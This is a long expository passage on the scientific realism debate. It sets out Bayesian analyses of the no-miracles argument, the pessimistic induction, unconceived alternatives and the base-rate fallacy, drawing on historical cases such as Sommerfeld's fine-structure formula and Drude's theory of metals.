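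Most physicists who have discussed the case think that Sommerfeld was lucky. Ralph Kronig called it "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics". The usual explanation is that Sommerfeld's two mistakes, leaving out spin and using classical instead of wave mechanics, happened to cancel. Stefan Keppeler supported this with detailed calculations. Sommerfeld had required certain quantities to be whole-number multiples of h, whereas a better approximation to quantum theory adds a half to each whole number. Keppeler found that the missing halves and the missing spin cancel exactly for hydrogen.

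In an earlier paper, *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, Vickers called it "almost certainly impossible" for a realist to explain Sommerfeld's success. By 2018 he had changed his mind. He now doubts that two separate errors cancelled, because spin is built into Dirac's theory and nobody can remove it to see what difference it makes. He also shows that in the simpler non-relativistic theory, adding the missing halves does not change the energies. He concludes that Sommerfeld succeeded because his theory shared enough mathematical structure with Dirac's.

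That may well explain the success, but it does not help someone who believed in 1916, because of the formula, that electrons travel round the nucleus in ellipses. That person applied the no-miracles argument to a whole theory and drew a false conclusion from a very precise success.

### Drude's electrons

It is easier to see what went wrong in the other case. Metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well. In 1853 Gustav Wiedemann and Rudolph Franz found that the ratio of the two conductivities is about the same for different metals at a given temperature, and Ludvig Lorenz later found that it rises in proportion to the temperature. Dividing the ratio by the temperature therefore gives nearly the same number for every metal, typically about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ in SI units. This number is called the Lorenz number, L.

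Paul Drude explained this in 1900 by treating the electrons in a metal as a gas of tiny balls that fly about freely and bounce off fixed ions. From this picture he derived both conductivities. When one is divided by the other, the time between collisions, which is hard to know, cancels out, leaving

L = v²cm / (3ne²T)

where v is the typical speed of an electron, c the heat capacity of the electrons in a given volume, m an electron's mass, e its charge, n the number of electrons in that volume and T the temperature. In an ordinary gas, v² is 3k_BT/m and c is 3nk_B/2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. Substituting these values gives

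L = (3/2)(k_B/e)² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸

The expression for L contains neither the temperature nor anything that varies between metals, so the theory explains why L is nearly constant and gives roughly the right value. Pizzochero (2025), in *Two Wrongs Make One Right*, counts this as a novel prediction because Drude had not used the measured conductivities to build the theory.

In 1928 Sommerfeld worked out the electrons' behaviour from quantum mechanics. His theory gives L = (π²/3)(k_B/e)², or 2.44 × 10⁻⁸, which agrees much better with the measurements. It also explains why Drude came so close. At room temperature the true value of v² is about 100 times larger than Drude's, and the true heat capacity is about 100 times smaller. The formula for L multiplies the two, so the errors almost cancel. Drude's errors about temperature also cancel, because in his theory v² rises with temperature and the heat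 capacity stays fixed, whereas in Sommerfeld's v² stays fixed and the heat capacity rises.

Pizzochero then asks what would have happened if Drude had corrected only one of his mistakes. Correcting only the speed would have made his prediction about 100 times too large, and correcting only the heat capacity would have made it about 100 times too small. Either corrected theory would have contained more truth than Drude's but predicted much worse. This is a problem for Newton-Smith's argument that better predictions are a sign of more truth, at least if he meant it to hold for every pair of theories.

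A realist can fairly call Drude's success modest, since his theory gives less than half the measured value of L. Drude's own figure was closer only because he made a further mistake, by a factor of two. The theory also implied that electrons add a great deal to a metal's heat capacity. Physicists knew well before 1928 that they do not, so someone who considered all the evidence would have had reason to doubt the theory. A realist can also treat Drude as a rare exception, like a student who gets a high mark by cheating. Pizzochero finds this second reply weak, because realists usually defend their view by studying particular theories, but he agrees that one case does not show that luck explains scientific success in general.

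### Theories nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford's main argument is about scientists more than their theories. Scientists often settle on a theory by ruling out every other explanation they can think of. This leads to the truth only if the true explanation, or something close to it, was among those they considered. Worrall, as we saw, would sometimes dismiss the possibility that it was not. Stanford argues from history that we should take that possibility seriously. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their time supported just as well and that later scientists accepted. He infers that many of our own theories probably have such unconceived alternatives too.

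One of the cases in his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) is Charles Darwin's theory of inheritance, pangenesis. In 1868 Darwin proposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, called gemmules, which collect in the reproductive organs and grow into similar parts in the offspring. On this theory, a girl has her father's nose because his nose produced gemmules that grew into hers.

In the 1870s Darwin's cousin Francis Galton suggested a different kind of explanation. On this view, the girl and her father have similar noses because both grew from hereditary material passed down in the family. The father's nose does not cause the daughter's, any more than one brother's red hair causes another's. Much of what Darwin knew about inheritance fitted this idea too. According to Stanford, Darwin had never thought of it, rather than having considered and rejected it, and he found it hard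 to follow when Galton explained it to him.

Biologists' next theories of heredity had the same weakness. Stanford also discusses August Weismann, who correctly predicted that sex cells receive half of the parent cell's hereditary material. Vickers includes this prediction on his list because the theory was wrong in other important respects, though he notes that some realists don't find it very impressive.

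Laudan's examples are theories that succeeded and were false, while Stanford's are occasions when scientists overlooked a good alternative. Realists often reply that we have far better evidence for modern medicine than anyone ever had for the four humours. This is a good answer to Laudan but a weaker one to Stanford, because evidence that rules out every known rival may not rule out unknown ones. To answer Stanford, a realist would have to show that scientists today are better at thinking of alternatives, or that the evidence rules out even those nobody has thought of.

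In a note to his 2003 paper, Stanford wrote that history threatens beliefs that scientists reach by elimination, whether or not the things concerned are observable. Much of what astronomers believe about supernovae could therefore be open to doubt, even though people can see supernovae. By the same reasoning, a belief about something unobservable could be safe if scientists had reached it in another way.

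The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this argument works only together with the older pessimistic induction, because an unconceived theory threatens realism only if it is radically different from the one we have. General relativity was unconceived in Newton's day, but it keeps Newton's law of gravity as a limiting case. If the theories that replace ours keep as much, realists will have lost little. Darwin's theory of heredity did give way to a radically different one, since modern genetics has nothing like the gemmules he thought the parts of the body send to the reproductive organs. But this is only one case, and Kyle Stanford needs many in which the overlooked theory was as different.

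## The sceptical Bayesian case: evidence may be unable to confirm truth

Laudan and Kyle Stanford argue from history, but other critics start from Bayes's theorem and ask whether any success could make a theory's claims about unobservables probable. Success could not do this if the theory's prior probability were zero, and it might not if a false theory could be right about everything observable. The theory might also imply something that observation contradicts. Nobody can say how well the theories we have not thought of would have predicted the same evidence. Some of these obstacles follow from the mathematics alone, while others arise only for people who start with certain priors.

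### A prior of zero

A theory that starts with a probability of zero stays there, but one with a very low prior can still become probable. Suppose someone gives a theory one chance in a million, and it then passes five tests. Each success is 20 times as probable if the theory is true as if it is false, whatever the earlier results were. Together the five successes multiply the odds by 20⁵, or 3.2 million, which raises the theory's probability to about 76%.

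A prior of exactly zero is hard to defend, because it means being certain that the theory is false. Nobody who thinks there might be electrons can hold it. But van Fraassen's account of agnosticism comes close. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he holds that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate. A scientific agnostic, in his terms, accepts theories in this way and neither believes nor disbelieves that they are true. His view does not require agnosticism, since a person can believe in electrons and still agree that this belief goes beyond what accepting a theory involves.

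A single probability cannot easily express the agnostic's state of mind. A probability of 0.01 looks like disbelief. A probability of 0.5 cannot be right for each of three theories that contradict one another, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1. Norton (2011) argues more generally that no single number can represent complete ignorance. Some Bayesians therefore represent a person's opinion with a set of probability functions, a model that Rinard (2013) describes in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*. We can picture the set as a committee whose members each hold an exact probability. Van Fraassen proposed that an agnostic's credence in a theory covers an interval whose lower limit is zero.

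Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 0.3, and the theory then has a success with the realist's likelihood ratio of 19. The committee member at 0.3 moves to 0.89 and a member at 0.01 moves to 0.16, but the member at 0 does not move. The interval now runs from 0 to 0.89, so strong evidence has left this agnostic less decided. Removing the member at exactly 0 would not help if others are arbitrarily close to 0, because some of them will still be very close to it after any given amount of evidence.

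Hájek's *Agnosticism meets Bayesianism* and Monton's *Bayesian agnosticism and constructive empiricism* both appeared in the journal *Analysis* in 1998. Monton argued that van Fraassen's proposal is not an adequate account of agnosticism, and he rejected Mark Kaplan's claim that it creates a problem for constructive empiricism. Hájek's *Objecting vaguely to Pascal's wager* (2000) considered vague opinions about God's existence that include a probability of zero. Duncan replied in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?* that this kind of agnosticism is a form of dogmatism.

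Duncan's charge seems fair in the case of science too. An agnostic whose credence ran from 0.2 to 0.8 would also be undecided at the start, but the same success would raise the interval to between 0.83 and 0.99. So an agnostic's credence does not have to extend down to zero. Someone whose credence does extend to zero has decided in advance that no evidence will lead to belief. That may be the right attitude to unobservables, but it needs an argument beyond the probability calculus.

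### The ceiling set by empirical adequacy

The likelihood ratio of 19 compares a theory's truth with its falsity in general. But the false theories include any that are wrong only about unobservables, and these pass every test that a true theory would.

Let A stand for "this theory is empirically adequate", and let T mean, for this argument, that the theory is strictly true. A true theory must be adequate, so if A implies an observation E, then T implies it as well. Both likelihoods are 1, and Bayes's theorem reduces to

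P(T | E) = P(T) / P(E)

P(A | E) = P(A) / P(E)

The two probabilities rise by the same factor, so the ratio between them never changes. Suppose that the probability of adequacy starts at 0.1 and the probability of truth at 0.01. The table shows how both change if a theory that is not adequate has one chance in ten of passing each test.

| | True | Adequate but false | Not adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
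| Before any test | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| After one success | 5.3% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| After two successes | 9.2% | 82.6% | 8.3% |
| After three successes | 9.9% | 89.2% | 0.9% |

The probability that the theory is true rises almost tenfold from 1%, but it can never pass 10%. It stays at a tenth of the probability that the theory is adequate, which can never pass 100%. The same priors also limit how low the false-positive rate k can be. The theory starts with a 99% probability of being false, which includes a 9% probability of being false but adequate. So k is at least 9/99, or 1/11, and a realist with these priors cannot claim that it is 0.05.

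Sprenger (2015), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, divides the realist's inference into a step from success to empirical adequacy and a step from adequacy to truth. Like Musgrave, he thinks that ordinary evidence cannot support the second step. Van Fraassen interprets even experiments on electrons without taking that step. On his account, when Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge, he filled in a number that the theory had left open and discovered a regularity in the observable world. Van Fraassen grants that belief in empirical adequacy also goes beyond the evidence, but he denies that someone who takes that risk might as well take the larger risk of believing the whole theory.

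Jon Dorling, a philosopher of science, argued in 1992 that evidence can turn a positivist, who believes only claims about observables, into a realist. This can happen if the ceiling is high enough. Suppose a positivist initially gives adequacy a probability of 4% and truth 3%. After two successes like those in the table, she should think the theory about 60% likely to be true, and further successes can take this up to 75%. However, no observation has favoured truth over mere adequacy. She thought from the start that the theory was 75% likely to be true if it was adequate, and the evidence has raised her confidence in its truth only by raising her confidence that it is adequate.

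The ceiling follows from the mathematics, but its height depends on the prior. A realist can defend a high ceiling by appealing to plausibility. Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, argues that scientists' judgements of plausibility are a proper part of confirmation and enter Bayes's theorem as priors. For example, Coulomb's law, that electric force weakens with the square of the distance, gained plausibility from Newton's law of gravity, which has the same form. According to Sprenger, anti-realists answer that reasons for setting a prior well above zero usually presuppose realism. There is also no neutral starting point. As Norton points out, updating removes the refuted possibilities and rescales the rest, so the ratio between the probabilities of two surviving possibilities is always the one someone chose at the beginning.

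Some observations might favour truth if the adequacy of a single theory does not imply them. Perrin's estimates of Avogadro's number agreed although they came from different phenomena. If molecules exist, the estimates should agree. If one theory merely gives the right observable results for gases and another does so for a different phenomenon, neither theory's adequacy guarantees that the estimates will agree. Their agreement is therefore a good reason not to be agnostic about molecules. An agnostic can still reply that the combined theory of all these phenomena is adequate but false, and the ceiling then applies again. But this reply requires giving that hypothesis a substantial prior, even though it does not explain why the estimates agree.

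Gideon Rosen turned the same reasoning against belief in adequacy. A theory that has been right so far may go wrong tomorrow, and present evidence does not favour "right about everything observable" over "right so far". So van Fraassen's followers should not argue that belief is unjustified whenever the evidence fits a weaker hypothesis equally well. Future observations can still favour lasting adequacy, because a theory that was only right so far could easily fail them, but no future observation that adequacy implies can favour truth over adequacy.

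### When a theory implies something false

A theory can also face evidence that later successes cannot outweigh. If the theory strictly implies that something will happen and observers find that it does not, the probability of their finding, given the theory, is zero, or close to zero if they may have made a mistake.

Salmon's example is Galileo's observation of Venus through a telescope. Ptolemy's system implied that Venus would always look like nearly the same crescent, but Galileo saw it change from a narrow crescent to an almost full disc, as Copernicus's system implied. The likelihood of this observation is 1 on Copernicus's system and 0 on Ptolemy's.

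If the Earth travels round the Sun, as Copernicus held, the stars should appear to shift during the year, but even Tycho Brahe detected no shift. Copernicus's system could be right only if the stars were enormously far away, which people at the time found very hard to believe. In Tycho's own system, the Sun went round a stationary Earth and the other planets went round the Sun. It fitted both the changing shape of Venus and the motionless stars, and Salmon thinks it was clearly the best theory available until Newton. Astronomers later measured the shift for the nearer stars and found that they really are enormously far away. The low likelihood of Copernicus's system had come from a false assumption about how far away stars could be.

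Most tests are like this, because scientists need auxiliary assumptions to get a prediction out of a theory. When the prediction fails, the likelihood is near zero only for the theory and the assumptions together. Critical Rationalism's *The Duhem Problem* (2018) describes a case that Dorling analysed in 1979, in which evidence contradicted the combination of Newton's theory and an auxiliary assumption. Dorling gave Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6. Suppose, for illustration, that the two are independent. Suppose also that the evidence had a probability of 0.05 if the auxiliary was false, whether or not Newton was right, and 0.001 if the auxiliary was true and Newton was wrong. The probability of Newton's theory then falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while that of the auxiliary falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

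Scientists who keep a theory after a failed prediction can therefore be reasoning well. Dorling (1982) adds in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* that a refutation has little effect on a theory if the evidence counts equally against its rivals.

A near-zero likelihood is still an obstacle when scientists are confident of both the observation and the auxiliaries. This is so whatever their prior for the theory, unless it is extremely close to 1. The obstacle is to strict truth. Boltzmann, for example, could not reasonably have thought atomic theory exactly right, given its trouble with specific heats. Realists can fall back on approximate truth, but they and their critics disagree about how much that helps when theories contradict each other.

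### Theories missing from the calculation

In the Newton example, 0.001 was the probability of the evidence if Newton's theory was false and the auxiliary true. Suppose somebody thinks of a plausible new theory that predicts the evidence, which raises this figure to 0.5. The same evidence now lowers the probability of Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.36, when before it hardly changed it.

This difficulty affects every calculation that uses P(S | not-T). "Not-T" covers the known rivals to T and everything that nobody has thought of, which Abner Shimony named "the catchall" in 1970, so it has no predictions of its own. Salmon calls the likelihood on the catchall "utterly intractable", because calculating it would require us to predict the future history of science.

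The statistician Barnard (2015), in *The "catch-all" factor*, gives the example of measuring the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. We can use Bayes's theorem to calculate the probability of each possible melting point. But californium might turn straight into vapour, soften gradually as glass does, or behave in some way that nobody has considered. The calculation gives no probability for any of these because it assumes that californium has a melting point.

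Salmon's solution is to compare theories instead of judging each one by itself. The catchall appears in the denominator of Bayes's theorem, which is the same for any two theories, so it cancels when we divide one posterior by the other:

P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E | T₁) / P(E | T₂)]

This is enough for choosing between two theories but not for believing the better one. Suppose T₁ and T₂ each have a prior of 0.4 and the catchall has 0.2. T₁ implies the evidence, and T₂ gives it a probability of 0.01. T₁ is then 100 times as probable as T₂, whatever the likelihood on the catchall. But the probability of T₁ ranges from 0.66, if the catchall also makes the evidence certain, to 0.99, if the catchall rules it out. If the catchall has a prior of 0.8 and the two theories have 0.1 each, the range is from 0.11 to 0.99.

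The likelihood on the catchall is unknown, but it cannot be more than 1, so confirmation is still possible. How much the unknown likelihood matters depends on the prior given to unconceived theories. Someone who sets that prior at 0.2 can be sure that T₁ is more likely true than false, but someone who sets it at 0.8 cannot.

The history of optics shows that a theory can do better than its rivals and still be badly wrong. In 1831 the physicist David Brewster agreed that the wave theory of light had been more successful than any other, but he thought it was false. He did not believe in the ether, and he had found that a gas can absorb light of one precise colour while letting through almost identical colours on either side. He could not imagine how waves in an ether would do this, and the particle theory he preferred could not explain it either. The explanation came from the twentieth-century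 physics that replaced both theories. Salmon writes that, with hindsight, the catchall was looking very strong.

Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, thinks this is the strongest version of Stanford's argument because it needs no induction from past theories to present ones. Realists believe well-confirmed theories, but scientists have estimated how well confirmed those theories are by comparing them with the alternatives they know. Rowbottom asks why anyone should be confident that these estimates would stay roughly the same if we knew all the alternatives. If realists have no good answer, he thinks it is reasonable to reject realism, even if there turn out to be no unknown alternatives.

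A realist can answer that people have looked for alternatives. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, works out when failing to find something is good evidence that it does not exist. Let *a* be the probability that a theory has no serious, equally well-supported rival, before we take account of the search. Let *f* be the probability that scientists would have found such a rival if there was one. Then

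P(no rival | none found) = 1 / [1 + (1 − f)(1/a − 1)]

If *a* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.9, the probability that there is no such rival rises to 0.91. If *f* is 0.1, it rises to only 0.53. Dellsén argues that *f* depends on things we can investigate, such as how long scientists have accepted the theory and how their community works. A theory that many competing researchers have examined for a century is safer than one that a small group accepted last year.

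This is a better answer to Rowbottom than a general appeal to success, because it separates theories that deserve more trust from those that deserve less. It works best where scientists have some idea of what kind of alternative to look for. Galton thought of an alternative to Darwin's theory of inheritance within about ten years. But physicists took more than two centuries to get from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's, although Newton's was one of the most closely studied theories in science. For theories like Newton's, even a long and careful search may leave *f* quite low.

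### The pessimistic induction as an update

A pessimist can also apply Bayes's theorem to the historical record, using hypotheses about successful theories in general. Suppose an optimist holds that 10% of successful theories are false, and a pessimist holds that 80% are. We look at seven successful theories from the past and find that six were false.

These figures are only an illustration. The six out of seven comes from Laudan's guess about the ratio, and nobody has counted. For any particular order of cases, the likelihoods are:

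Optimist: 0.1⁶ × 0.9 = 0.0000009

Pessimist: 0.8⁶ × 0.2 ≈ 0.052

The evidence favours the pessimist by about 58,000 to 1. Even someone who started at 1,000 to 1 for the optimist should end at about 58 to 1 for the pessimist, so disagreement about priors would hardly matter here.

The ratio depends on the optimist's figure. If the optimist had expected 30% of successful theories to be false, the evidence would favour the pessimist by only about 100 to 1. The calculation also treats the seven cases as independent, but Laudan's list includes two kinds of ether and two theories of heat. If all six false theories shared one mistake and so counted as a single case, the ratio would be less than 2 to 1.

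A much more serious problem arises if someone chose the cases because they were false. Suppose there have been 1,000 successful theories, of which 100 are false on the optimist's hypothesis and 800 on the pessimist's. A historian who sets out to find six false ones can do so in either case. The likelihoods are then equal, so the six examples support neither side. Even with a weaker bias, where a false theory is ten times as likely as a true one to get into the sample, the same seven cases favour the pessimist by only about 2 to 1. So the argument needs a fair sample, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone has provided one.

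Even a fair sample of old theories would not establish how many present theories are false. Suppose one hypothesis, the pessimist's, is that 80% of successful theories in every period are false, and a rival hypothesis is that 80% of those before 1950 were false but only 10% of later ones are. Both predict the pre-1950 record equally well, so that record cannot change the ratio of their probabilities. The pessimist has the same difficulty here that the realist had with theories that are adequate but false. To get from past theories to present ones, the pessimist needs a reason to think that the rate of falsity has not changed.

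The update also concerns only the share of successful theories that are true. Sprenger notes that the historical record can count against realism both by suggesting that false theories often succeed and by lowering the prior. Only the first makes success weaker evidence of truth. Suppose that 80% of successful theories are false, but that only 1% of all theories are true. Success then raises the probability of truth from 1% to 20%, which multiplies the odds by about 25. This factor is larger than the realist's 19, even though most successful theories are false. The philosopher Colin Howson has objected that the no-miracles argument cannot establish truth without a prior, however rarely false theories succeed.

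## The view that both arguments ignore the base rate

The physicians who put the chance of illness at 95% had ignored how rare the disease was. Howson's *Realism and the No-Miracles Argument* (a chapter of his 2000 book) argues that realists make the same mistake about theories. They reason that a false theory could match the electron's magnetism to nine decimal places only by luck, with a chance of about one in a billion, and conclude that the theory is almost certainly close to the truth. But one in a billion is the probability that the theory would succeed if it were false, not the probability that it is false given that it has succeeded.

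Howson gives the example of a suspect whose DNA matches DNA on a murder victim's clothes. An innocent person has about 1 chance in 10 million of matching. But several reliable witnesses independently place the suspect far away at the time. Suppose their evidence puts the odds against guilt at a billion to one before the DNA test. The match then raises the probability of guilt to only about 1%.

Howson uses an experiment imagined by the statistician Ronald Fisher to explain why the argument so often seems sound if it is a fallacy. A woman says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. She tries eight cups, four of each kind, and correctly picks out the four with the milk first. Someone who was guessing would have a 1 in 70 chance of doing this. If she did it repeatedly, most of us would believe her, but partly because we already think other explanations, such as a hidden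 accomplice, are far-fetched. If she said she did it by telepathy, the same results would make us suspect an accomplice.

Howson therefore accepts a no-miracles argument that includes a prior. The theory's prior must not be too small and must be much larger than the combined prior of all the false theories that would also explain the success. He regards such priors as subjective estimates, which realists had hoped to avoid.

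### A base rate hidden in the premises

Someone can put a base rate into the argument without noticing. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, give an example in which P(S) is 0.9, P(S | T) is 0.95 and P(S | not-T) is 0.05. The probability that a successful theory is true is then 0.997. These figures do not mention a prior, but they imply one:

0.9 = 0.95 × P(T) + 0.05 × [1 − P(T)], so P(T) = 0.85/0.9 ≈ 0.94

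The theory was therefore 94% likely to be true before anyone knew whether it would succeed, and success added only about five percentage points. If P(S) were 0.06 instead, the same likelihoods would imply a prior of about 1%, and success would raise the probability to only 18%.

P(S) has to be the probability of success before we know the result, so a realist can't justify a high P(S) by pointing out that a theory such as QED has succeeded. We could try to estimate P(S) from the share of theories that succeed, but Magnus and Callender point out that nobody can list all the theories that scientists have considered. If we count only the theories that scientists now accept, nearly all are successful. But scientists accepted them largely because they were successful, so the false theories among them will be successful too. The false-positive rate in that population is therefore close to 1, which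 makes success almost no evidence of truth.

### The same objection to pessimists

Success can be a good test of truth even if most successful theories are false. Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, uses this point against Laudan, who guessed that about six out of seven successful theories of the past were false. Suppose that true theories always succeed and only 5% of false ones do. If 8 theories in 1,000 are true, those 8 succeed, and so do about 50 of the 992 false ones. False theories then outnumber true ones among the successful by about six to one, as Laudan guessed. According to Worrall, Lewis's own example has a less accurate test, which is wrong a fifth of the time for true and false theories alike. It produces the same ratio if 1 theory in 25 is true.

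This preserves success as a test, but it gives no reason to believe a successful theory, since six out of seven would still be false. Lewis suggests a realist can add that true theories used to be rare and are now common. Worrall finds such a sudden change fanciful. How large it must be depends on how confident the realist wants to be. With a 5% false-positive rate, a successful theory is more likely true than false once the base rate rises from 8 in 1,000 to about 48 in 1,000. For a successful theory to be 90% likely to be true, the base rate would have to reach about 310 in 1,000. Lewis thinks only a thorough survey of past theories, including the unsuccessful ones, could show whether history supports the realist, and nobody has attempted one.

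Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, defends the pessimists' argument by returning to its original purpose, and thinks that realists should go back to disputing its premises. Lewis's objection seems to fail against a pessimist who claims only that most successful past theories were false, because that is what a six-to-one ratio means. But it works against a pessimist who infers from the ratio that success is unreliable as a sign of truth.

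### Magnus and Callender's dilemma

Magnus and Callender think the missing base rate explains why the debate continues. Pessimists keep looking for false theories that succeeded, and realists answer with stricter definitions of success. Neither side can draw conclusions about present theories from these cases without a base rate, which both sides hardly discuss.

Doctors can find the base rate of a disease in other ways. Infected people may eventually develop symptoms, or there may be a more expensive test that makes fewer mistakes. A true theory shows no further signs of being true, because realists have already counted its novel predictions and other successes. Magnus and Callender conclude that realists face a dilemma. If realists know roughly what share of our theories is true, they must have some other way of recognising true theories, so the no-miracles argument is superfluous. If they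 don't know, they must assume the share is fairly large, which begs the question against the antirealist.

Knowing the base rate would not make the argument superfluous. A doctor who knows how many people in a town have a disease still needs a test to find out which people have it. Similarly, if we knew that 10% of candidate theories were true, success would raise a theory's probability to 68%, given the realist's likelihood ratio of 19. But this helps only if we can learn what share of theories is true without first identifying the true ones. Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann have proposed estimating that share from how often theories succeed.

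Magnus and Callender advise philosophers to stop asking about science as a whole and ask about particular things, such as atoms or neutrinos. Nobody became convinced that atoms exist by reasoning that most atomic theories turn out to be true. Arguments about particular things sometimes need base rates, but scientists can often find them. Physicists discovered the W boson, a particle involved in the weak nuclear force, by recording events that looked as the theory predicted. Other processes can produce similar events, and the discovery would have been doubtful if such events were common. The physicists could work out how common they were from theories of other particles, which they had tested separately.

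Someone could object that those theories need base rates too, and so on without end. Epidemiologists have a similar problem because they measure how common a disease is with fallible tests, and they cope by comparing different tests. Magnus and Callender see no reason why physicists cannot do the same. They add that an objection this broad would amount to scepticism about all knowledge.

Worrall calls Magnus and Callender's advice incoherent because he thinks that arguments for particular theories also need the no-miracles intuition. Callender replied that the advice is incoherent only for someone who already sees the arguments that way. The discovery of the W boson gives Worrall some support. Physicists could calculate how often known processes would imitate the particle, but not how often unknown ones would. To ignore the unknown processes, they had to judge that one was unlikely to imitate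 the particle so well.

### Attempts to do without a base rate

Worrall agrees that the argument is fallacious in its probabilistic form, but he thinks realists should never have put it in that form. Scientists do not draw theories at random from a population, and it is unclear which population Fresnel's theory would have come from. Nobody has any grasp of the set of all possible theories, and the theories of chemistry and biology have no bearing on whether light is a wave. We could count only Fresnel's theory and the particle theory, the one rival physicists had at the time, but that would leave out every theory nobody had thought of.

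Magnus and Callender suspect that the argument appeals to people only because they commit the base-rate fallacy. Worrall answers that he knows the fallacy well, does not commit it, and is still drawn to the argument by a success like Fresnel's. He explains that it seems implausible for such a "nice" theory to get the bright spot right and yet be badly wrong. Howson would say that calling the theory nice gives it a reasonably high prior. Worrall accepts this translation and objects only that it adds nothing. They therefore disagree less than they seem to, since both think that realism depends on a judgement of plausibility that nobody can prove. Worrall is content to start from that judgement, while Howson stresses that another person may start from a different one.

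Psillos tried to show that we can sometimes ignore a base rate. His *Thinking About the Ultimate Argument for Realism* (2003) replies to Howson, and Dyck's *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy* (2023) examines three cases from a later version of that reply. All three cases start from a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised. In a city, 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness to a night-time accident says that the cab was blue, and tests show that she identifies colours correctly 80% of the time in such light. Most people conclude that the cab was 80% likely to be blue, but the correct answer is 41%.

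Psillos first points out that the witness probably knows that most cabs are green. She will tend to say "green" when in doubt, so we should trust her more when she says "blue". Similarly, scientists who expect most theories to be false will be slow to accept one. Dyck replies that this caution lowers the false-positive rate, but we still need a base rate. If the base rate of true theories were 1 in 1,000 and only 1% of false theories got past the scientists, a successful theory would still be just 9% likely to be true.

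Psillos also suggests that a base rate matters only if it helps to explain what happened. A theory's falsity does not explain its success, so he thinks we can ignore how common false theories are. Dyck objects that being healthy does not explain a positive test result either, yet a doctor who ignored how many people are healthy would tell many of them that they were ill.

The third case is about fairness. If judges followed the probabilities in a long series of such accidents, the Green company would lose every case, although its cabs had caused only 59% of the accidents. Psillos thinks scientists would be similarly unfair to their theories if they rejected every successful one because true theories are rare. But Dyck points out that if the judges ignored the base rate and trusted the witness, the Blue company would lose every case, with its cabs responsible for only 41% of the accidents.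 Doubting a theory also doesn't seem to wrong anyone.

Howson (2013), in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, concluded that Psillos's rescue of the argument fails and that there is no realistic hope of another. According to Dyck, Howson treated Psillos's inability to supply a base rate as an admission of defeat and did not discuss the three cases. Dyck's answers to those cases seem right to methodologists of either camp who accept Bayes's theorem, because none of the cases removes the prior from the theorem.

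Devitt, in *The "No-Miracles Argument" Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Fallacy*, rejects the comparison with disease testing. He argues that realists make a claim only about well-established theories, which scientists have tested thoroughly and now agree on. All of these theories are successful, whether they are true or false, so the base rate of truth among them is the same as the proportion of successful ones that are true. That proportion is what realists are drawing a conclusion about, so they cannot be neglecting it.

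Devitt compares well-established theories to the chefs at restaurants with three Michelin stars. Suppose someone argues that most of these chefs trained at a few leading schools, because that would best explain their success. Devitt thinks it does not matter to this argument how many chefs in general went to those schools, but it does. Suppose that 1 chef in 100 went to one of them, and that those who did are 20 times as likely as other chefs to earn three stars. Only about 17% of three-star chefs will then have gone to a leading school. We can check where a chef trained, but not whether a theory is true. Devitt himself thinks that the no-miracles argument is weak and that realists have not adequately supported its conclusion. He may be right that they do not commit the base-rate fallacy, but they still have to say why most well-established theories are true.

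Many realists, like Devitt, prefer to talk about explanation instead of probability. Dyck thinks this creates problems for them. If explanatory reasoning departs from Bayes's theorem, a person who follows it can accept a series of bets that is sure to lose money. If it agrees with the theorem, the realist has to show that good explanations deserve a reasonably high prior, which antirealists will dispute. A realist who insists that only truth can explain success also can't use Lewis's answer to the pessimist, which is that there were so many false theories that many of them succeeded by luck.

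### Several successes of one theory

So far we have assumed that each theory has had one success, but good theories have many, and repeated success can overcome a very low prior. If a theory has a prior of 0.001, three successes with a likelihood ratio of 20 each raise its probability to about 0.89, provided the successes are independent.

Cornelis Menke has used repeated success to defend the no-miracles argument. According to Dyck, he argues that the wave theory of light had several successes while its rivals had none, so the base rate of truth in nineteenth-century optics must have been high enough for the argument to work. Suppose 999 false theories each have a 5% chance of passing each of three tests. On average, about 135 would pass exactly one test and 7 would pass two, and there would be only about a 12% chance that any passed all three. So if the successes were due to luck, we should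 expect many theories with a single success for each one with several. However, physicists had only a few theories of light, so the lack of theories with a single success is not strong evidence against luck.

Dyck points out that Laudan used the same wave theory as an example of a successful theory that was false, because there is no ether. Fresnel's repeated successes were probably not luck, but he may have succeeded because his equations were right, not because the ether existed. If so, the successes were not independent, because they all came from the same equations. A theory with the right equations and the wrong ether would pass one test after another.

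Suppose that 10 of the 999 false theories have the right equations and pass every test, while the other 989 have a 4% chance of passing each one. A false theory still has a 5% chance of passing the first test, but later successes count for much less:

| Tests passed | Probability of truth if successes are independent | Probability of truth if 10 false theories have the right equations |
|---|---|---|
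| One | 2% | 2% |
| Two | 29% | 8% |
| Three | 89% | 9% |

In the last column, the probability that the theory is true never rises above 1 in 11, however many tests it passes, because the 10 false theories with the right equations pass them too. Tests of very different phenomena give stronger support, as when Perrin's separate ways of counting molecules agreed, because a single equation is less likely to fit them all by luck. A realist can also count any theory with the right equations as approximately true. Then 11 of the 1,000 theories are approximately true, and a theory that passes three tests is more than 99% likely to be one of them. But someone who reasons this way has good evidence for Fresnel's equations and hardly any for his ether.

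## The realist reply from how often theories succeed

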